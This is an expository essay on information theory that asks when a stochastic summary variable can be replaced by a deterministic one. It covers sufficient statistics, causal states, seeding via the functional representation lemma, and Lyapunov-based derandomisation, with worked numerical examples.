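# When a stochastic summary variable can be replaced by a deterministic one

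## What is a stochastic summary, and what would replacing it mean?

A summary variable is a quantity computed from data and then used in place of the data, usually to predict something else. Examples are a batting average and the cluster number that a retailer's software assigns to a customer. We call the data X, the summary T, and the target to be predicted Y. A rule p(t|x) gives the probability of each summary value t when the data are x. If, for each x, the rule puts all the probability on a single value, then T is a function of X and the summary is deterministic. If the rule spreads the probability over several values for some x, the summary is stochastic, and two people who apply the same rule to the same data can get different values.

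Clustering can produce a stochastic or a deterministic summary. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (Geiger and Amjad, 2016) defines soft clustering as a rule that gives each data point a probability for each cluster. Hard clustering is the special case that puts each point in exactly one cluster.

Stochastic summaries are the best solutions to some optimisation problems, including the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to a target. In Bayesian models, the most useful summary is often an unobserved cause, such as the bias of a coin, whose exact value the data don't determine. Deterministic summaries are easier to work with because anyone can recompute one from the data and get the same value. Whether a deterministic summary can always replace a stochastic one depends on what counts as a replacement and what counts as a loss, and defining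 either precisely requires a few quantities from information theory.

### The quantities

The entropy of a variable, H(X), measures how uncertain its value is. It is the sum of p(x) log(1/p(x)) over all values x, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy and a constant has 0. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a race among eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and 1/64 for each of the other four. The entropy is 2 bits. A fixed-length code needs 3 bits to name the winner, but a code that gives likelier winners shorter codewords needs only 2 on average. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, state the general result that the best code a receiver can decode as it arrives has an average length between H(X) and H(X) + 1 bits.

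Most of what follows uses one example. Let X1 be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let X2 be a copy of X1 that is wrong with probability 0.1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 0.45, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 0.05. Each bit is still fair on its own.

Conditional entropy, H(X1|X2), is the average uncertainty about X1 that remains for someone who has seen X2. Whatever X2 turns out to be, X1 agrees with it with probability 0.9, so

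H(X1|X2) = 0.1 × log(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

By the chain rule, H(X1,X2) = H(X2) + H(X1|X2) = 1.469 bits. The conditional entropy H(X1|X2) is zero exactly when X2 determines X1. H(T|X) is therefore the natural measure of how stochastic a summary T of X is, and it is zero when the summary is deterministic. Strouse and Schwab (2016) call it "noise entropy" in *The deterministic information bottleneck*.

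The mutual information I(X1;X2) is the drop in uncertainty about X1 from learning X2, which here is H(X1) − H(X1|X2) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It is symmetric in the two variables and is zero only when they are independent. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains the conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), as the value of knowing Y for predicting X when Z is already known. Conditioning can increase mutual information. For example, if E records whether the copy is wrong, then X2 and E together determine X1, so I(X1;X2|E) is 1 bit.

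The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares a true probability distribution P with a forecast Q. It is the sum of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outcomes y. Jeon and Van Roy show that, up to a constant, it equals the forecast's expected log-loss, the penalty used to train most neural networks. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the forecast is 50%, the divergence is 0.531 bits per flip. The order of the distributions matters, since a fair coin with a forecast of 90% heads gives 0.737 bits.

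Mutual information is a KL divergence between the real joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. For the noisy bits this is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), again 0.531. KL divergence can therefore measure, in bits, how far a claim such as "these two are independent" is from being true. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use it this way for every structural claim in *Natural Latents*. They also show that the error for the claim "T is a function of X" is exactly H(T|X), which puts leftover noise and leftover dependence on the same scale.

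The last tool is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then I(X;Z) can be no larger than I(X;Y). Copy X2 once more, with the same one-in-ten error rate, and call the result X3. Now X1 and X3 differ with probability 0.18, and they share 0.320 bits where X1 and X2 shared 0.531. Bédard's proof takes two lines. The chain rule splits I(X;Y,Z) in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

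The final term is zero because Z depends on X only through Y, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). The proof does not assume that the processing is deterministic, so it also applies to noisy summaries. A summary T depends on the target Y only through the data X, so I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y). No summary of X1 can carry more than 0.531 bits about X2.

### Noise that comes off cleanly, and noise that does not

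Suppose X1 is the data, X2 is the target, and the summary is T = (X1, C), where C is an unrelated fair coin flip. This very simple stochastic summary has an entropy of 2 bits, and H(T|X1) is 1 bit. By the chain rule, its information about the target is I(X1;X2) + I(C;X2|X1) = 0.531 + 0 bits. Dropping C makes the summary deterministic and halves its entropy, while keeping all 0.531 bits about X2. Dropping a thousand such flips would also lose no information about X2, so a large H(T|X) is poor evidence that the noise is useful.

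The bias of a coin is a harder case. Suppose the bias, meaning the probability of heads, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and someone flips the coin 1000 times and then 1000 times more. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias accounts for all the dependence between them. It also fits the definition of a stochastic summary, because a value drawn at random from the distribution of the bias given all the flips has the same joint distribution with the flips as the true bias does.

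We can write the bias in binary. The first digit shows whether it is above or below one half, the second halves the range again, and so on. A batch of 1000 flips locates the bias to within a couple of hundredths, which usually settles the first digit but doesn't help with the tenth. The table shows the result of trying to keep the settled digits and discard the rest, as with the unrelated coin flip, using a normal curve to approximate the uncertainty after each batch.

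| Binary digits of the bias kept | Bits still uncertain after one batch | Bits of dependence left between the batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | under 0.01 |

Every digit dropped removes some noise, but unless the cut is well past the fourth digit, it also loses information the two batches share. With a cut around the fourth digit, the noise kept and the shared information lost are about equal, and neither is small. That digit is partly signal and partly noise, so no cut separates the two cleanly. Wentworth and Lorell calculate exact results for a case similar to keeping one digit. They take the median flip of the first batch (whether heads or tails came up more often) and find that someone who has seen only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is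 close to one half.

More flips shift the blurred zone but don't remove it. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) showed in *Predictability, complexity and learning* that when a series of observations comes from a model with finitely many parameters, the information its past carries about its future grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. For a coin, quadrupling the number of flips adds roughly one more binary digit.

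### Coarsening, recomputing, seeding

"Making a summary deterministic" can mean any of three operations, and readers can easily mistake results about one for results about another.

Coarsening replaces the summary T with a function of it, g(T). Dropping the attached coin flip and truncating the bias to four digits are both examples. By the data processing inequality, g(T) has no more information about the target than T does. But g(T) may still be stochastic, because merging values of T doesn't necessarily remove all its noise.

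Recomputing means using the data X to build a new summary f(X), which need not resemble T. For example, f(X) could be the number of heads in all 2000 flips. A recomputed summary is deterministic by construction, and the question is how well it can replace T.

Seeding keeps T but moves its noise into a separate variable. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, start from a known result, the functional representation lemma. For any data X and any noisy variable T, there is a variable Z, independent of X, such that T is a function of X and Z. Someone can draw Z as a seed before the data arrive and give a copy to everyone involved. For them, T is then a deterministic function of X.

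The noisy bits show how much the three can differ. Let X1 be the data, X2 the target, and T the summary, a copy of X1 with an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. T carries 0.320 bits about X2 and has a noise entropy of 0.469 bits.

Coarsening T doesn't produce a useful deterministic summary. T has only two values, so g(T) either keeps them distinct, with all the noise still in place, or merges them into a constant that carries no information. Recomputing the summary as f(X1) = X1 removes the noise and gives 0.531 bits about X2, more than T gives. But it also carries a full bit about X1, compared with 0.531 for T, which is a drawback if the noise was added on purpose to limit what the summary reveals or how many bits it takes to send.

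T can be seeded by drawing Z in advance, equal to 1 with probability 0.1, and flipping X1 whenever Z is 1. This leaves the joint distribution of T and X1 unchanged. The summary is now a deterministic function of the data for someone who holds Z, but H(T|X1) is still 0.469 bits for anyone who does not. The holder of the seed can also undo the flip and recover X1, which gives them 0.531 bits about the target instead of 0.320, so in practice the seed has become part of the summary. The lemma covers every stochastic summary, so any of them can be written as a deterministic function of the data and a seed.

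Coarsening often stops at a summary that is only approximately deterministic. The online essay *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* takes this to mean that the conditional entropy H(T|X) of the summary T given the data X is close to zero, and notes in a footnote that this may not imply other definitions, such as a function of the data that equals the summary with high probability. For summaries with discrete values, it does imply that such a function exists, because guessing the most likely value of T from the data is wrong with probability at most half of H(T|X) in bits. For example, the first digit of the coin's bias has a conditional entropy of 0.04 bits, so the guess is wrong at most about 2% of the time. The converse fails because a function could match T in 99 cases out of 100 while in the remaining case T is one of 2^1000 equally likely strings, which is enough to bring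 the conditional entropy to about 10 bits.

### What counts as a small loss

The least demanding standard is to compare I(T;Y) for a single target Y before and after the replacement. Geiger and Amjad prove that if the only aim is to keep as much information as possible about one target with a limited number of clusters, some hard (deterministic) clustering is at least as good as every soft (stochastic) one.

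Satisfying several conditions at once is harder. In the noisy-bits example, we might want a summary T that makes X1 and X2 conditionally independent and can be determined from either bit alone. These are the deterministic form of the requirements for what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent. Setting T = X1 meets the independence condition exactly, and X1 determines T, but X2 alone leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about T. A constant T is known from either bit but leaves all 0.531 bits of dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained. Under these conditions, T = X1 is barely better than no summary, although it was the best possible summary for predicting X2.

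Noise can help when the same rule has to summarize two variables. In an example from Geiger and Amjad, the rule sorts three items into two clusters, and the goal is for the labels of two related variables to share as much information as possible. The best rule in their grid search assigns the middle item to the first cluster with probability 0.65 and reaches 0.0316 bits, while the best deterministic rule reaches 0.0288. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it is about a tenth of the stochastic rule's total, and it shows that deterministic clustering is not always optimal.

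A third standard concerns how the loss scales. Suppose a stochastic summary meets its conditions with a total error of ε bits, and someone proves that a deterministic one exists with an error no larger than some bound. If the bound is 10ε, an original error of 0.001 bits becomes at most 0.01, and a perfect stochastic summary guarantees a perfect deterministic one. A bound proportional to the square root of ε also goes to zero, but more slowly. With a factor of 1, 0.001 becomes 0.032. A bound of ε + 1 bit never falls below 1 bit, even if the stochastic summary is perfect. One extra bit is negligible for a message a million bits long, but it makes the bound useless for the noisy bits, where a constant already achieves an error of 0.531 bits.

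## When does a deterministic summary lose nothing at all?

If a stochastic summary keeps all the information the data contain about a single target, a deterministic summary can always replace it with no loss and no added cost. This result belongs to the theory of sufficient statistics, which began with Fisher's *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922). Fisher studied data from a family of distributions with an unknown parameter, such as the bias of a coin. Here the parameter is the target Y.

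A summary T is sufficient for Y if, for someone who knows T, the distribution of the data no longer depends on Y, so that p(x|t,y) = p(x|t). The usual test is the Fisher–Neyman factorisation theorem. A deterministic summary T(x) is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

p(x|y) = h(x) × g(T(x), y),

where h does not involve the target and g involves the data only through T. For discrete data, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficiency* (2016) shows in a few lines why the split is enough. All data values with the same t have the same g, which cancels, so the probability of x given t is h(x) divided by the sum of h over those values, and Y has dropped out. For n flips of a coin with bias y, a sequence with k heads has probability y^k (1−y)^(n−k). We can take h to be 1, and g depends on the flips only through k, so the number of heads is sufficient.

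The Bayesian version gives Y a probability distribution and requires I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), the most that the data processing inequality allows. Since T depends on Y only through X, the chain rule gives

I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T),

so T is sufficient exactly when I(X;Y|T) is zero. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, prove this equivalence for any "probabilistic function" of X, so the definition covers stochastic summaries too.

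### The coarsest sufficient summary

The full data set is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee any compression. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic. For discrete data, we can build one by putting two data values x and x′ in the same group whenever P(Y|x) = P(Y|x′), and letting S(x) be the group that contains x. S is sufficient because the group determines the posterior distribution of Y, and learning which member of the group occurred would not change it. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, calls the posterior itself a canonical sufficient statistic, and S is a label for that posterior.

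For discrete data, the grouping gives an exact minimal sufficient statistic for any joint distribution of X and Y. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) asserts that such statistics exist only for very special distributions, which is wrong as stated in this case. Sufficient statistics that stay small as the data grow are rare, however. Under some regularity conditions, the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem limits these to exponential families, which include coin flips and the normal and Poisson distributions. For other families S still exists, but it may be nearly as large as the data.

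### Why S can replace any sufficient summary

Suppose T is a stochastic summary that is exactly sufficient for Y. Take any data value x and summary value t that can occur together.

The rule that sets T uses only X and noise unrelated to Y. For someone who already knows x, learning t therefore adds nothing about the target, and P(Y|x,t) = P(Y|x). But T is also sufficient, so for someone who already knows t, learning x adds nothing, and P(Y|x,t) = P(Y|t). Together these give

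P(Y|x) = P(Y|t).

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so every data value that can produce t has the same posterior and belongs to the same group. Thus t determines the group, and S is a function of T with probability one.

The costs follow. S is a function of T, so I(X;S) is at most I(X;T). S is also a function of X, so I(X;S) equals H(S). Since mutual information never exceeds entropy,

H(S) ≤ I(X;T) ≤ H(T).

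The deterministic summary has no more information about the data, and no more entropy, than the stochastic one. In this case, coarsening T also gives the same variable as recomputing a summary from X, which is not true in general.

I(X;T) exceeds H(S) by exactly I(X;T|S), which is the information T wastes on differences between members of the same group. Suppose the data are the noisy-bits variable X1 and 20 irrelevant coin flips, and the target is X2. Then S is X1, which takes 1 bit, while a summary that copies everything takes 21.

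Armstrong proves a version of this identity for every summary, sufficient or not. A value drawn from p(t|s), using only S, has the same joint distribution with Y as the original T. It carries I(X;T|S) fewer bits about the data than T does and is just as informative about the target. But the drawn value is usually still stochastic, so this result does not show that a deterministic summary can replace an insufficient one. The inequality H(S) ≤ I(X;T) can also fail when T is not sufficient. For the noisy copy of X1, for example, I(X;T) is less than one bit, while H(S) is one bit.

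The proof also doesn't cover the bias of a coin. With two batches of flips, the true bias is not a summary of the first batch, because learning it would help someone who has seen that batch predict the second one better. A value drawn at random from the distribution of the bias given the first batch is a summary of that batch, but it isn't sufficient. Batches with 500 and 510 heads could both lead to a draw of 0.505, although they give slightly different predictions.

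With continuous data, S is still a function of T, but H(S) and I(X;T) are often both infinite, in which case comparing them doesn't show which variable keeps less information about X. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) concludes that for continuous data, the information bottleneck's objective has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics.

### Three coin flips

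Suppose the bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and X records three flips in order. The sequences HHH and TTT each have probability 1/4, and the other six each have probability 1/12. The posterior for the bias depends only on the number of heads. Its mean is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 after zero, one, two or three heads, respectively. The four posteriors differ, so S is the number of heads. The four counts are equally likely, so H(S) is 2 bits.

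The table compares S with other summaries. One gives the flips in a randomly shuffled order. Another shuffles them with probability one half and otherwise keeps the true order, without indicating whether they were shuffled.

| Summary T | Bits about the bias, I(T;Y) | Bits about the data, I(X;T) | Entropy, H(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips in order | 0.63 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Flips shuffled half the time | 0.63 | 2.17 | 2.79 |
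| Flips always shuffled | 0.63 | 2.00 | 2.79 |
| Number of heads (S) | 0.63 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Majority result | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both shuffled summaries are stochastic and sufficient, and counting the heads in either one gives S. The always-shuffled sequence has the same I(X;T) as S because its extra 0.79 bits are pure noise, so only the entropy H(T) distinguishes the two. This reveals a gap in a theorem of Shamir and colleagues, which identifies the minimal sufficient statistics with the summaries that have the least I(X;T) among those with the most information about Y. Their proof assumes that T is a function of X. If stochastic summaries are allowed, the always-shuffled sequence also has the least I(X;T), but it isn't minimal because it can't be computed from the number of heads.

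The majority result is deterministic but not sufficient, because it is the same for two heads and three heads, which have different posteriors. Armstrong makes the same point about classifiers, where a predicted label is sufficient only if all the data values that receive it have the same posterior.

S also depends on the target. If the target were the result of the first flip, the number of heads would no longer be sufficient, and S would be that result.

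### Predicting a time series

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) applies the same grouping to sequences of discrete observations whose statistics do not change over time. The data are the entire past and the target is the entire future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures. "Causal" is weaker here than in everyday use, and means only that one kind of event reliably follows another, with fixed probabilities.

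Shalizi and Crutchfield first show that no function of the past predicts the future better than the causal state. They then consider rival functions that predict equally well. If a rival grouped pasts from two causal states together, its forecast for that group would mix two different distributions. Such a mixture has higher entropy than its parts have on average, so the rival would predict worse. Each group of an equally good rival must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts with zero total probability.

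Two theorems follow. The causal states have the lowest entropy of any equally predictive grouping. They are also unique up to relabelling among groupings with the same predictive power and the same finite entropy, again ignoring pasts of probability zero. Both theorems cover only deterministic functions of the past. But the argument for a general sufficient T applies here too, so a stochastic memory that predicts the whole future equally well must also determine the causal state, and therefore can't have lower entropy.

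The optimality of causal states depends on having to predict the whole future. Suppose two pasts give the same probabilities for the next ten observations but different ones after that. They belong to different causal states, yet someone who needs to predict only those ten observations could merge them and use less memory without predicting any worse.

We can turn the noisy bits into a time series by making each bit a copy of the previous one, flipped with probability 0.1. Only the latest bit matters for prediction, so there are two causal states, and their entropy is 1 bit. The past and the future share only 0.531 bits of information. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the entropy of the causal states is never less than this shared information, and that the two are equal only if the future determines the causal state. Here it doesn't, because seeing the entire future would still leave 0.469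 bits of uncertainty about the latest bit. So even the smallest summary that loses nothing can store much more information than it provides about the future.

### When posteriors almost match

That difference grows if the error rate in the chain rises from 0.1 to 0.499. The two posteriors still differ, so S still has two values and an entropy of 1 bit, but it carries only about three millionths of a bit about the next observation. At an error rate of exactly 0.5, the posteriors coincide, so S is constant and has zero entropy.

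S needs even more bits when X has more values. Suppose X has a thousand equally likely values, Y is a single bit, and the probability that Y is 1 rises in equal steps from 0.5 for one value of X to 0.500001 for another. No two posteriors are equal, so S must distinguish all thousand values, which takes log(1000) = 9.97 bits. When the probabilities are spread narrowly around one half, the mutual information between X and Y in bits is approximately 2/ln 2 times their variance, which here is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ bits.

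A constant T is almost sufficient here, since it loses only those 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ bits. But I(X;T) = 0 while H(S) is about 10, so the inequality H(S) ≤ I(X;T) fails by about ten bits. With a million data values in the same narrow range, it would fail by about twenty, so no correction term that depends only on the information lost can repair it. The proof fails because it assumes that all data values that can produce a given t have exactly the same posterior. Here their posteriors are only nearly equal, and the grouping treats them as different.

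The same difficulty arises whenever we have to estimate the posteriors. Estimates from a finite sample will differ slightly even when the true posteriors are equal, so grouping only exact matches could put almost every data value in its own group. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the probabilities are known exactly. This is reasonable for a mathematical model, such as the one-dimensional spin chains in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), for which an analytical method can find the causal states.

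The obvious remedy is to merge posteriors that are close. This works for the thousand values above, where a single group is enough, but it is harder to apply to 1000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. S, the number of heads, has 1001 equally likely values and an entropy of 9.97 bits, and it carries 3.9 bits of information about the next 1000 flips. Counts of 500 and 501 give almost the same forecast, and so do 501 and 502, but merging every such pair would eventually put 0 and 1000 in the same group. Any useful grouping therefore has to separate some neighbouring counts whose forecasts are nearly identical. The exact theory doesn't determine where to separate them, or how much smaller a summary could be for a given loss. Armstrong leaves approximate sufficiency to a separate error analysis, and later results on code lengths address part of the problem.

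## Can the randomness be removed by fixing it in advance?

Fixing the randomness in advance works when there is a single target. We can write any stochastic summary T, whether or not it is sufficient, as g(X,Z), where the seed Z is independent of the data. Fixing Z at one value z leaves g(X,z), a deterministic function of the data. With a suitable z, this function has at least as much information about the target as T and no more possible values. Controlling its entropy, or meeting several requirements at once, is harder.

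The functional representation lemma, which guarantees the seed, has a short proof when T has finitely many values. For each data value x, cut the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each summary value t, with lengths p(t|x). Draw Z uniformly from the interval, independently of X and Y, and let g(x,Z) be the summary value whose segment contains Z. Then g(x,Z) equals each t with probability p(t|x).

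The chain rule splits the information that T and Z together hold about the target in two ways:

I(Z;Y) + I(T;Y|Z) = I(T;Y) + I(Z;Y|T).

The first term is zero because the seed is independent of the target, and the last cannot be negative, so I(T;Y|Z) ≥ I(T;Y). The left side is the average, over seed values z, of the information that g(X,z) carries about Y. At least one z gives a value no lower than this average, so g(X,z) for that z is at least as informative about Y as T is.

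Suppose a shop has three equally common kinds of customer, who make a purchase with probability 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. A clustering rule puts the first kind in cluster 1 and the third in cluster 2, and assigns the middle kind by a fair coin flip. The cluster carries 0.221 bits of information about whether the customer buys. Always putting the middle kind with the first raises this to 0.350 bits, while always putting it with the third lowers it to 0.184. The average of the two is 0.267, above 0.221, as the inequality requires. But one fixed seed is worse than the coin, so we have to compare them before choosing.

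### The same result from convexity

Geiger and Amjad reach this conclusion without mentioning a seed. They write a clustering rule as a matrix with a row of probabilities for each data value. Every such matrix is a weighted average of deterministic ones, which have a single 1 in each row. With N data values and M clusters, N(M−1)+1 deterministic matrices are always enough. For a thousand data values and ten clusters, that is 9,001 matrices out of a possible 10^1000.

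A soft clustering is a mixture of hard ones, weighted by the probabilities of a random seed that picks among them. When the distribution of the data is fixed, mutual information is convex in the clustering rule, so a mixture carries at most the average information of its components. The soft clusterings form a polytope whose corners are the hard ones, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Someone looking for the best hard clustering can therefore search the continuous space of soft ones without changing the maximum, although the problem remains NP-hard.

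The argument also works for two related variables if each has its own rule, but it can fail if both must use the same rule. In Geiger and Amjad's three-item example, the soft rule that beats every hard one mixes function A, which groups items 1 and 2 (weight 0.65), with function B, which groups items 2 and 3 (weight 0.35). We can calculate what each combination of functions achieves from the example's joint distribution.

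| Rule for the first variable | Rule for the second variable | Bits the two labels share |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.0281 |
| B | B | 0.0222 |
| A | B | 0.0563 |
| Soft rule | Same soft rule, separate noise | 0.0316 |

The soft rule draws its noise separately for the two variables, so 45.5% of the time it applies A to one and B to the other. That combination is by far the most informative. Fixing the noise in advance would select that combination, but the problem requires the same rule for both variables. The best single function, which groups items 1 and 3, is slightly less informative than the soft rule.

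Geiger and Amjad prove that a shared hard rule is optimal in some special cases, such as when the two variables are always equal. For joint distributions built from pairwise distances between data points, they have numerical evidence but no proof.

### The price in entropy

Fixing the seed never raises the entropy on average, because the average entropy of g(X,z) is H(T|Z), which is at most H(T). The comparison with I(X;T) is less favourable. Since X and Z together determine T, the chain rule gives

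H(T|Z) = I(X;T) + I(X;Z|T).

The last term is the extra information that results from fixing the seed, and it depends on which seed we choose. Let T be a fair coin flip C that is independent of the data bit X1, so that I(X1;T) is zero. If the seed is C itself, this term is zero. Now suppose the seed records whether C and X1 differ. This seed is also independent of X1, and together with X1 it determines T. Once it is fixed, T equals either X1 or its opposite, so the term is one bit.

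The plain lemma puts no limit on this waste. The strong functional representation lemma, which Li and El Gamal proved, guarantees a seed with

H(T|Z) ≤ I(X;T) + log(I(X;T) + 1) + 4.

Their construction for discrete summaries gives each summary value t an independent random waiting time from the same exponential distribution. These times are the seed. When the data x arrive, the construction divides each waiting time by p(t|x) and selects the value with the smallest result. It selects each value t with probability exactly p(t|x).

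Someone who holds the seed can rank the summary values before seeing the data by dividing each waiting time by the overall probability p(t). The winner is usually near the top of this list. Li and El Gamal show that the logarithm of its rank averages at most I(X;T) + 1.53 bits. Encoding a whole number with no fixed upper limit takes somewhat more bits than its logarithm because the code must also convey how long the number is, which adds the logarithmic term.

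The best current constants come from Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, who proves two bounds:

H(T|Z) < I(X;T) + log(I(X;T) + 2) + 1,

H(T|Z) < I(X;T) + log(I(X;T) + 4) + 0.24.

The second bound is tighter once I(X;T) exceeds about 0.9 bits. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the form of the underlying bound and the key arguments, which Li verified and wrote up. The table gives the maximum excess over I(X;T) that each bound allows.

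| I(X;T) in bits | Li and El Gamal | Li, first bound | Li, second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.531 | 4.61 | 2.34 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 7.46 | 4.58 | 4.05 |
| 1000 | 13.97 | 10.97 | 10.21 |

There is little room for improvement when I(X;T) is large. Li shows that the worst-case overhead then approaches log I(X;T) + 0.081 bits, and that no bound stated only in terms of I(X;T) can have a smaller constant. In the example that proves this, the data are a random subset of a long list and the summary is a random member of the subset. The seed with the smallest overhead is a random ordering of the whole list, and the summary is whichever member of the subset comes first in that ordering.

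The bounds can be useful even when H(T) is infinite. Let T be a sample from the posterior distribution of a coin's bias after 1000 flips, starting from a uniform prior. T is continuous, so its entropy is infinite, but it carries only about 4.4 bits of information about the flips. Li's second bound therefore guarantees a seed Z with H(T|Z) below 7.7 bits, whereas the number of heads has an entropy of 9.97 bits. Averaged over the seed, the resulting functions carry at least as much information about the next 1000 flips as T does, which is about 3.6 bits, compared with 3.9 for the number of heads.

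### Summaries with equal information and different prices

Two summaries with the same I(X;T) can differ in how much H(T|Z) exceeds it. The noisy copy of X1, wrong one time in ten, carries 0.531 bits about X1. So does a summary that reports X1 correctly with probability 0.531 and is otherwise blank. For the second summary, the seed can determine in advance whether the summary is blank, so H(T|Z) is exactly 0.531 bits and the excess is zero.

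For the noisy copy, no seed does so well. Li and El Gamal prove that H(T|Z) is never less than

−Σ ∫ q(s) log q(s) ds,

where the sum runs over the summary values t, the integral runs from 0 to 1, and q(s) is the probability that p(t|X) is at least s. If T has only two values, some seed reaches this minimum. For each value of the noisy copy, q(s) is 1 up to s = 0.1, then 1/2 up to s = 0.9, and then 0. Each integral contributes 0.4 bits, for a total of 0.8.

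*Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, by Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), gives a seed that achieves the minimum for any two-valued summary. The seed Z is uniform between 0 and 1, and T is 1 if p(1|X) is at least Z and 0 otherwise. For the noisy copy, T is always 1 when Z is below 0.1 and always 0 when Z is above 0.9. For Z in between, T equals X1. T therefore has one bit of entropy 80% of the time and none the rest of the time. The more obvious seed, which flips X1 with probability 0.1, gives a full bit every time.

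Flamich and colleagues call the quantity in the formula the functional information and extend it to continuous summaries. They prove that the smallest achievable H(T|Z) is between the functional information and 1.45 bits above it. They also give an example with three summary values in which no seed attains the lower bound.

### One objective or several limits

Some methods score a summary T with a single number. The deterministic information bottleneck, for example, uses I(T;Y) − βH(T), where β sets the penalty for each bit of entropy. On average over seeds, fixing the seed does not lower the first term or raise the entropy, so some fixed seed gives a function that scores at least as well as T.

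Fixing the seed may not work when entropy and information have separate limits. For the noisy copy of X1 with the threshold seed and the target X2, the entropy averaged over the seed is 0.8 bits, and the information about X2 is 0.8 × 0.531 = 0.425 bits. No function of X1 has at most 0.8 bits of entropy and at least 0.425 bits of information about X2. A constant has no entropy but carries no information. The only other functions are X1 and its opposite, which each carry 0.531 bits but have 1 bit of entropy. The seeded summary meets both limits only on average, by using X1 for some seed values and a constant for others.

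Li and El Gamal face this problem in data compression, where both average message length and average distortion must stay low. They pick two seed values and use a biased coin to choose between the resulting functions, which adds at most one bit to the entropy. The summary is still stochastic, but all its noise comes from that coin. With more limits, the same geometric argument may need as many seed values as limits.

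A single seed is enough if we can accept larger errors. Suppose there are k kinds of error, none of which can be negative, and we know the average of each over the seed. If we divide each error by its average and add the results, the sum averages k. Some seed therefore gives a sum of at most k, and for that seed no error is more than k times its average. With three kinds of error, for example, we can fix one seed that keeps each error to at most three times its average. This helps only if the averages are small, and seeding can raise them above the errors of the original stochastic summary.

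Stochastic rules can also outperform deterministic ones when the score isn't a simple average. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that stochastic classifiers do so systematically for some performance measures other than accuracy. The gap is closely related to how much probability falls on atoms, which are single values with positive probability. When there are no atoms, a much stronger result is available for replacing stochastic rules with deterministic ones.

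### When the data supply the randomness

In *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) proved a theorem that removes randomness without choosing a seed. Suppose X has no atoms, as when it follows a continuous distribution, and both T and Y have finitely many values. Then some function f(X) has the same joint distribution with Y as T does. Replacing T with f(X) preserves every quantity that depends only on this joint distribution, including I(T;Y), H(T) and every error rate. This replacement can satisfy many conditions at once, whereas fixing a seed may fail to preserve even two.

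For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y equal 1 with probability X and 0 otherwise. Let the summary T also equal 1 with probability X and 0 otherwise, drawn independently of Y given X. Then T and Y are both 1 with probability 1/3, both 0 with probability 1/3, and different with probability 1/3.

To reproduce this, we need a set of x values with total length 1/2, so that f(X) = 1 with probability 1/2. The integral of x over the set must be 1/3, so that f(X) and Y are both 1 with probability 1/3. The interval from 5/12 to 11/12 meets both requirements. If f is 1 on this interval and 0 elsewhere, f(X) has the same joint distribution with Y as T does, even though X determines f(X).

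The general proof first replaces the stochastic rule with one that uses only finitely many sets of probabilities, which divides the data into regions where the rule is constant. Suppose the rule gives a certain summary value with probability 0.3 in some region. By a theorem of Lyapunov, the region has a subset with exactly 30% of the region's probability both when Y is 0 and when Y is 1. The deterministic function takes that summary value on the subset. Repeating this for the other summary values and regions completes the function.

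Reproducing T exactly means reproducing its weaknesses. In the example, T and f(X) both carry 0.082 bits about Y, while a cut at one half would carry 0.189. The theorem also doesn't preserve the information about the data. T carries 0.279 bits about X, but f(X) carries one bit.

Dvoretzky and colleagues considered a statistician who sees X, doesn't know which of finitely many distributions produced it, and chooses one of finitely many actions. If none of the distributions has atoms, for any randomised way of choosing there is a non-randomised one with the same expected loss under each of them. *On the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (2006) extends this to very general sets of actions and to any measurable loss.

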